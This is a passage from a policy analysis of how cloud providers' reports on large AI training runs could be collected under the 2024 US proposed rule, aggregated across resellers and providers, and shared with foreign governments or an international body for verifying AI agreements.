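Commerce has little direct power over a company in Singapore, so the 2024 proposed rule would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Each provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran written customer identification programs, certify those programs to Commerce every year, and hand over a copy within ten days of a request. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to give providers up to a year to set this up.

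An American reseller counts as a provider. It would report training runs directly to Commerce and maintain its own identification program, though it could adopt the program of the company it rents from if that company agreed.

A foreign reseller would have to report a training run to its provider within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The provider would have to send the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The provider's deadline can therefore pass before the reseller's does. If the French developer signs on 1 March and the reseller learns on 1 May that the developer is training a large model, the reseller has until 16 May to report, but the provider's deadline passed on 31 March. A final rule should count the provider's deadline from the day it receives the reseller's report.

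The consequences for a reseller depend on which duty it neglects. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, a provider with evidence that a reseller has no working identification program must take steps to close the reseller's account. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller hasn't fixed the problem. If the reseller has failed to report training runs, the provider must notify it of the alleged violation and ask for proof that it has complied or corrected the violation. If the reseller still doesn't comply, the provider must suspend service until it receives "adequate assurances". The rule sets no deadline for this exchange, so a training run could finish before the exchange ends.

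The text is also unclear about longer chains. Its definition of a foreign reseller could include a firm that rents from another reseller, but the bureau's commentary limits the term to firms that have an account with a US provider. Suppose the Singaporean company rents to a Malaysian one, which rents to the French developer. On the narrower reading, the Malaysian company is just a customer with no duty to identify anyone. A final rule should require every company in the chain to pass on its customer's identity, down to the company that runs its own software on the chips.

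### Who checks the reseller

Commerce could inspect a reseller's written program, but the proposed assessments and audits cover only American providers. It could ask a foreign reseller for more information about training only after receiving a report, so it couldn't ask a reseller that had reported nothing. The bureau's cost estimate assumes that foreign resellers would comply. The bureau said it couldn't estimate how many there are, because only the providers know.

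In practice, the provider would have to do the checking. BSA objected that a provider can't judge whether a reseller is making a "good-faith effort" to prevent misuse, so it asked Commerce to drop the duty to close accounts. The objection is fair because the standard is vague, but a provider can avoid having to judge good faith by writing concrete terms into its contract, such as a right to audit the reseller's customer list and allocation records.

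A bigger weakness is that the provider has a strong incentive to accept weak assurances from the reseller. At $2 per chip-hour, the reseller in the example pays the provider about $350 million a year. Suspending the reseller would end that income and cut off many customers who had done nothing wrong.

Banks face a similar problem with correspondent accounts, which a US bank holds for a foreign bank whose customers then send money through them. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which penalises Bank of America for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, sets out the duties. A US bank must assess the money-laundering risk of each account and have checks reasonably designed to detect and report suspected laundering through it. For some higher-risk foreign banks, it must also find out whether they serve other foreign banks through the account, which is like looking for a second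 reseller.

Since 2001, the US Treasury Secretary and Attorney General have also been able to subpoena a foreign bank's records relating to its US correspondent account. If the bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, they can order the US bank to close the account. The cloud proposal includes no similar power over foreign resellers. Such a power would let Commerce obtain allocation records without relying on the provider's willingness to upset a large customer, but Congress would probably have to grant it.

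Commerce's January 2026 Federal Register rule on some chip exports to China requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. This gives the chips' owner a reason to ask who is behind a reseller, but the requirement doesn't address how much computing the users do.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), warned that foreign governments might demand the personal data that foreign resellers collect for identity checks, or copy the rule to target dissidents and journalists. Dissidents and journalists don't rent thousands of accelerators, so checking only customers who do would largely avoid these privacy risks.

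### Intermediaries in Chinese tender documents

The best public evidence of such chains comes from tender documents that Chinese institutions publish. In August 2024, Reuters reported on more than 50 of these documents from the previous year, in an article also carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. The documents showed that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries rather than directly to Amazon.

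Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan ($27,996) through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, for an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 14,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 2 × 10^22 operations on H100s, or one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's cloud but told Reuters it hadn't gone ahead.

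In a much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, those 4,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 230 days, and would pass a reporting threshold of 3 × 10^24 in about 70 days. A company in Hefei fulfilled the order, but the documents didn't name the cloud provider and Reuters couldn't identify it, so the chips may not have belonged to an American company.

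These documents prove that intermediaries connected Chinese users with American clouds, but not that anyone used those intermediaries to train a large model. The purchases with a named American provider were small, and some weren't for raw computing power. Sichuan University, for instance, bought 40 million tokens of access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud through a local supplier. The review covers only institutions that publish their tenders, so it is weak evidence about private AI companies, which have more money and disclose less.

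The rentals were lawful, and Amazon replied that it complies with all applicable US laws. Two former Amazon executives told Reuters that the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. A provider may therefore know more about an intermediary's customers than appears in its account records.

More recent cases involve far more computing power, but foreign companies own most of the chips, as with Megaspeed. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology group Tencent had gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan through a third party. That third party had a contract with Datasection, a Japanese company with about 15,000 of these chips. That many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about nine days. The 2024 proposal would not have covered the arrangement, because no American company was renting out the machines.

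### Two reports on the same chips

Most chains of this kind are ordinary commercial arrangements that don't involve China or concealment. Large clouds often rent from smaller ones when they run short of chips. CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in AI computing, disclosed in its 2025 stock-market filing that 62 percent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. In June 2025, Reuters reported that CoreWeave would supply computing capacity to Google, which would use it to serve OpenAI.

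If every provider had to report its large customers, both companies in such a chain might report the same chip-hours. Suppose a small cloud rents 10,000 chips to a large one for 120 days, and the large one rents them to a developer. Each cloud reports 28.8 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but a regulator that adds the two reports together gets 2.07 × 10^26. A developer that honestly declares 4 × 10^25 operations then appears to have had 19 percent utilisation instead of 39 percent, and has to explain an extra 28.8 million chip-hours that come only from double counting.

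The 2024 proposal could have produced such duplicates for foreign developers. It covered transactions "for" a foreign person, so the small cloud would have to report a rental to an American customer if it knew that a foreign developer would use the chips. A provider might also report a foreign reseller's bulk rental, because it "could result" in training, and later forward the reseller's report on the actual developer. The form doesn't require providers to identify the data center or the company that supplied the machines, so Commerce would struggle to recognise the overlap. Commerce also couldn't safely delete reports just because they looked alike, since a developer can rent similar clusters from two providers at the same time.

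A final rule could solve this by making each report identify the machines, the company that supplied them and the company that received them. The regulator would count chip-hours only from the company that deals with the developer, and use the others' reports to check that company's figures. In the Singaporean example, the chip-hours of all the reseller's customers, plus any idle time, should add up to the 175 million on the provider's invoice. The reseller could report its small customers as a single total. Tax authorities check value-added tax in much the same way, by matching sellers' invoices with buyers' records.

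BSA's proposal that customers notify the government themselves could help here, because providers would check that each customer had done so. Commerce could issue a reference number for each notification, and every company in the chain could put that number on its own report. The regulator would then have the provider's independent figures and could easily spot duplicates.

### Adding up several providers

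Unlike double counting, dividing a developer's compute among providers makes it look too small. Leading developers routinely use several providers. By November 2025, OpenAI had contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

The 2024 proposal applies to each transaction separately and has no clause for adding up a customer's compute across providers. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips from each of four providers for 100 days. At 40 percent utilisation, each provider's chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. Under a threshold of 10^26, none of the four would have to report on the basis of its own rental, so the regulator would receive no report even though the total exceeds the threshold and each provider has applied the rule correctly.

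With a threshold of 3 × 10^24, all four providers would report, which is another reason to set it low. The regulator would still have to recognise that the four reports concern one developer. The reports might list different beneficial owners, so the regulator should add up the compute they report by ultimate parent company, identified by registration number so that differences in spelling don't matter.

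It makes more sense for a government office to add up each customer's chip-hours across providers, and tell the providers nothing, than for the providers to do it themselves. They could in theory pool the figures through a body like the consortium the proposal encourages them to join, which shares data about cyberattacks in ways that protect privacy. But each provider would then learn something about how much its customers buy from its competitors.

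The sum would be most useful for checking a developer's declared total of chip-hours for a year. It can't show how large any single run was, because the developer in the example might have trained four unrelated models. It makes sense to treat the four rentals as one possible run only if developers can train a model across separate sites.

### Training across separate sites

Developers already split training runs across data centers. In the usual method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs spread over multiple data centers. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, across multiple data centers. That November, Microsoft announced that it had connected new sites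 in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated fibre network so that they could work on the same training run.

None of these companies published the number of operations or each site's share, so the largest multi-site run isn't known. In each case the sites seem to have belonged to a single provider, so one report could have covered the whole run if the rule counted all of that provider's sites together.

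Runs spread across companies have been much smaller. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines from different contributors on three continents. It used a trillion pieces of text and about 6 × 10^22 operations. In 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion pieces of text, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

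Larger runs of this kind look feasible. Epoch AI argued in October 2025 that developers could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. A developer that rents from a few big clouds also has much better network connections than volunteers on the internet. No public example exists at frontier scale, but this may be more because coordinating several providers is inconvenient than because of any technical limit.

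Reinforcement learning is especially easy to split between providers, because the machines that generate answers only need occasional copies of the new parameters. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used contributors around the world to generate answers in 2025. If a developer rented its generating machines from one provider and its learning machines from another, the first could have most of the chip-hours and the second most of the arithmetic, so neither alone could estimate the size of the run correctly.

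Rules that count one cluster at a time are out of date because a training run can span several data centers. The interim test in Order 14110, for instance, could have missed a run like Gemini 2.5's, however many operations it took. The 2026 remote-access rule counts linked data centers together, but it measures their capacity, not the size of a run.

A rule for checking declarations should count the whole run, wherever its parts took place. The developer knows all the parts, so its declaration should list every site and provider and each one's share of the operations. Each provider can then confirm its own share without knowing about the others.

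Providers could also help the regulator notice when part of a training run has gone unreported. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter, so sites that exchanged a full set of updates every five minutes would each send almost 300 terabytes a day. Some methods need far less traffic, so light traffic would be only weak evidence that a run used a single site. But if a provider reported heavy, regular traffic between a customer's cluster and machines elsewhere, and the developer had declared only one site, the regulator would know to ask where the other machines were. If they belonged to a company in Norway, the U.S. regulator would not receive a provider's report on them.

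## Passing cloud reports to other states or an international body

The Norwegian government could collect the missing report and send it to Washington, but no international agreement seems to require this yet. Even if one did, the recipient of a report would have little power over the company that wrote it. Under a rule like the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department could audit or fine an American provider, but the European Commission or a treaty organisation would have to rely on what the US government passed on.

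The US government might withhold or alter a report to protect an American developer's trade secrets, hide work for its own military, or conceal a run that broke an agreed limit. It could also limit what reports reveal without falsifying anything, by setting a high threshold or leaving chip-hours off the form, as the 2024 proposal did.

Cloud reports are most useful abroad when the developer and the provider report to different governments, as when a French company trains a model in Virginia. If an American company trains there, the developer's declaration and the provider's report both pass through the US government, which could alter them to match before anyone abroad saw them.

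### Three ways to share

| What crosses the border | Who could falsify it | Who could detect that | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result of a comparison | Developer, provider, or the authority that compares the accounts | Mostly insiders and intelligence agencies | Very few |
| The reports themselves, through national authorities | Developer, provider, or the authority that forwards the reports | The recipient, if the figures are inconsistent | Large customers' names, scale, dates and sites |
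| The reports themselves, directly from providers | Developer or provider, perhaps on a government's orders | The international body, which could also compare its copy with the government's | The same, but for every member's companies in one place |

Suppose an agreement requires its members to declare every run above 10^25 operations. If governments share only results, the French authority sends a developer's declaration and list of cloud accounts to its American counterpart. The American authority compares these with the cloud provider's reports and replies that the records match, that they conflict, or that it has no report. When an American developer uses an American cloud, the American authority does the whole comparison itself and tells the other members the outcome.

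The other members can't check that outcome. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this kind of arrangement indirect verification. The report predicts that a government under scrutiny will prefer it because it protects secrets, while a government doing the checking will prefer direct access because the information is more reliable. Most members would be in both positions and would have to decide whether they cared more about hiding their own data or seeing everyone else's.

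One remedy is for members to send experts to inspect each other's authorities, as countries in the Financial Action Task Force do for money-laundering rules. The experts could repeat a random sample of comparisons. If an authority had falsified five results out of 100, repeating 20 would have a 68 percent chance of exposing at least one of them. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 20 percent. Sampling is a fair defence against routine cheating but a poor one against a single hidden run, which may be what the other members fear most.

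Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if a government may ask unlimited questions. It could halve the possible range for a developer's total each time by asking whether the total exceeds the midpoint, and seven answers would narrow the range to less than 1 percent of its original width. The agreement should therefore allow questions only about fixed thresholds.

If governments share the reports themselves, each provider files with its national authority, which forwards the report to the other members or to an international body. The recipient can then repeat the arithmetic, look for implausible utilisation, and add up a developer's rentals across countries, but only from the reports that governments forward.

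Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments for data about computations, and cloud providers could use them for their reports too. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches the file if anyone changes them. Each provider could send a commitment to the international body on the day it filed its report with the government. The body would then know that the report existed and could tell whether the government had altered it before passing it on. Commitments wouldn't help if the government had told the provider what to write.

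Sharing full reports exposes much more. A competitor could use chip-hours and dates to estimate how large a customer's next model will be and when it will be ready. The location of a cluster could also interest a hostile military. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider this risk manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

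Providers could instead report directly to the international body, which would also receive the developers' declarations and compare the two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which providers would log large customers' usage and report suspicious activity to oversight bodies, and regulators would inspect the logs and identity records. If the provider also sent its report to its own government, any difference between the copies would show that someone had changed one.

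Tax reporting offers a precedent. Under the US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, banks in most partner countries report their American customers to their own government, which forwards the data to the IRS. Switzerland and Japan instead agreed that their banks would report to the IRS directly. The United States won cooperation by threatening a 30 percent tax on certain payments to banks that refused. Control over access to American chips might give it similar leverage over foreign clouds, but nobody has comparable leverage over American ones.

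Direct reporting would also create a single store of every leading developer's plans, which would be a major target for spies. Governments would demand exemptions for their own accounts. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it would be very unlikely to let a treaty organisation see the bills. Exempt accounts would be an obvious place to hide a training run.

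### Legal limits on sharing

Several US statutes would make officials cautious about sending reports abroad. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorizes it, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a regulation can provide this authorization only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

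The confidentiality rules would also depend on how Commerce collected the report. If it obtained chip-hours through export licences, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would probably apply. That act keeps licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that export filings are also open to the responsible US agencies but not to the public, and that even approved private auditors would need a special system to see them. If Commerce collected declarations under the Defense Production Act, a company could request confidential treatment, which only a presidential finding about national defense can override.

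None of these statutes rules out a confidential exchange between governments. But they leave the decision largely to American officials, so a foreign government could not count on receiving a report that embarrassed the United States. A treaty that Congress wrote into US law could require officials to share the reports.

The Stored Communications Act complicates reports to Commerce more than reports abroad. Its ban on giving customer records to the government covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States. As far as that act is concerned, an American provider could give billing records, though not a customer's content, to a treaty organisation without the customer's consent.

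The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only part of a cloud report, because it protects information about people and not a company's chip-hours. The protected information includes the names of founders, the contact details of engineers, and many of the IP addresses and device identifiers that, according to Heim and colleagues, providers already collect. The GDPR restricts transfers of such data to countries outside the EU and to international organisations. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for the data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though a provider may have other grounds for a transfer. The simplest solution is to leave personal data out of the shared report and identify companies by registration number.

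Records of chip-hours may still fall under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when doing so would conflict with EU or national law, such as trade secret law. An international agreement can make a foreign demand enforceable here too.

Without an agreement, a provider can face conflicting laws. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to comply with valid warrants and other legal orders for data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails held in Dublin. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An American provider with records in Shanghai might therefore have to break one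 country's law to obey the other's.

The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia, but they cover only serious crime. They show that close allies will let each other's authorities approach their companies, at least for a narrow purpose and with agreed safeguards.

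### Cloud records in published verification schemes

Researchers who propose ways to verify an international agreement on AI generally give cloud records less weight the more they expect governments to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald, who are mainly concerned with companies that evade US export controls, include cloud records in their proposal for "compute provisioning audits". Twice a year, a cloud provider would calculate how many operations each large customer ran, using allocation logs, bills and utilisation, and report the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. If a foreign cloud had to limit how much computing it sold to certain customers in order to buy American chips, the audits could enforce that limit.

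They rate the audits as "medium" in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade them, and say the rating reflects their judgment, not tests. They acknowledge that most of their methods depend on documents that a company could falsify. They suggest that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. This is reasonable for agreements between friendly governments but much less convincing for rivals, because the auditor would be checking documents from a company whose own government might be helping it cheat.

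In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those already available tend to be of limited use for a treaty. Cloud records, for example, miss clusters that developers own, and nobody combines them across providers. Ansari goes too far in treating Executive Order 14110 as having shown that cloud reporting is workable, since Commerce never finalized the reporting rule.

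*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), does not include cloud reports among its ten methods, which include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, whistleblowers and inspections. The paper assumes that one party is actively hiding its work. Inspectors would get cloud records mainly by visiting data centers, where they would examine chips' activity logs and records of training runs, but the paper warns that the operator could doctor the logs. The 
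listed method closest to using billing records is financial intelligence, which looks for large purchases of AI hardware, but buyers can hide these behind shell companies.

Baker and colleagues treat a cloud provider's report as a claim that itself needs to be verified. Providers and developers would declare which clusters they own and how they use them. These declarations would be checked against six separate layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Financial audits are only a supplement, because companies can forge documents. They assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and customers might all collude under their government's direction, so a bill that matches a declaration is weak evidence that the declaration is true.

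According to the paper, cloud reports have one use that doesn't depend on trusting the provider. A provider should notice a forbidden run on its machines before a foreign inspector does. If the provider reports the run, the customer is probably to blame, but if an inspector finds it unreported, the provider was probably involved.

Harack and colleagues also doubt that records alone are enough, because a government can show inspectors a genuine information system while keeping a second, secret one. They would combine declarations with other evidence, such as a register of who owns each AI chip and intelligence that might reveal an undeclared site. They think nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change that. Most of this effort would go into confidential computing, monitoring hardware and a neutral data center for running tests.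 Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets.

Other recent work concentrates on hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust, but it doesn't address undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses whether mechanisms are technically feasible and sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that largely determine whether a cloud report can cross a border.

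Until the new hardware is ready, inspectors could do some of its work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as visits to data centers, can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. An inspector with a cloud report would at least know which building to visit and how many chips should be there.

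### Would a government believe a rival's companies?

A state would have strong reasons to distrust a foreign cloud provider's reports. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and American agencies can serve companies with secret orders. Even a company from a neutral country may secretly belong to a foreign government. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments, as The Washington Post reported in 2020.

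A false cloud report would also be easier to produce than most other deceptions. Hiding a cluster takes land, power and construction workers, while changing a customer's chip-hours might take a few people in a billing department. Physical checks can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide shipments to China, and a government could stage a far more elaborate deception.

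A rival government might also exaggerate the computing use it reports. If an American company's data center in Malaysia reported that a Chinese customer had performed 10^26 operations, Beijing could suspect that Washington had inflated the figure to justify new export controls. The customer could answer with its own invoices and logs, but other governments would then have to decide which of two interested parties to believe.

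American technology companies do sometimes challenge their government in public. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant up to the Supreme Court, and Egan and Heim cite Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. But a foreign government sees only the orders that companies contest openly, so these cases offer little reassurance about secret orders.

A rival's reports are worth accepting because they commit the rival to specific figures. If a provider reports 15,000 chips at a site in Virginia, foreign analysts can compare that with chip sales, the site's power supply and what former employees say. The provider's later reports also have to be consistent with the first. This makes it easier to catch the rival government in a lie than if it had filed nothing. But it works only if the recipient has good sources of its own, which favours countries with large intelligence services.

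Smaller countries would probably need an international body. Baker and colleagues expect governments to trust a third party more than they would trust a rival not to steal their secrets, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. It would also depend on governments to report truthfully even when doing so was inconvenient, and Harack and colleagues note that states have not reported consistently to the World Health Organization during major health emergencies.

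Allies could share reports more easily. The European Commission and the US government already exchange sensitive information in other fields. They could start with full reports, minus individuals' names, on cross-border rentals, such as a French developer renting computing power in Virginia. For purely American runs, the Commission would still have to trust what the US government told it.
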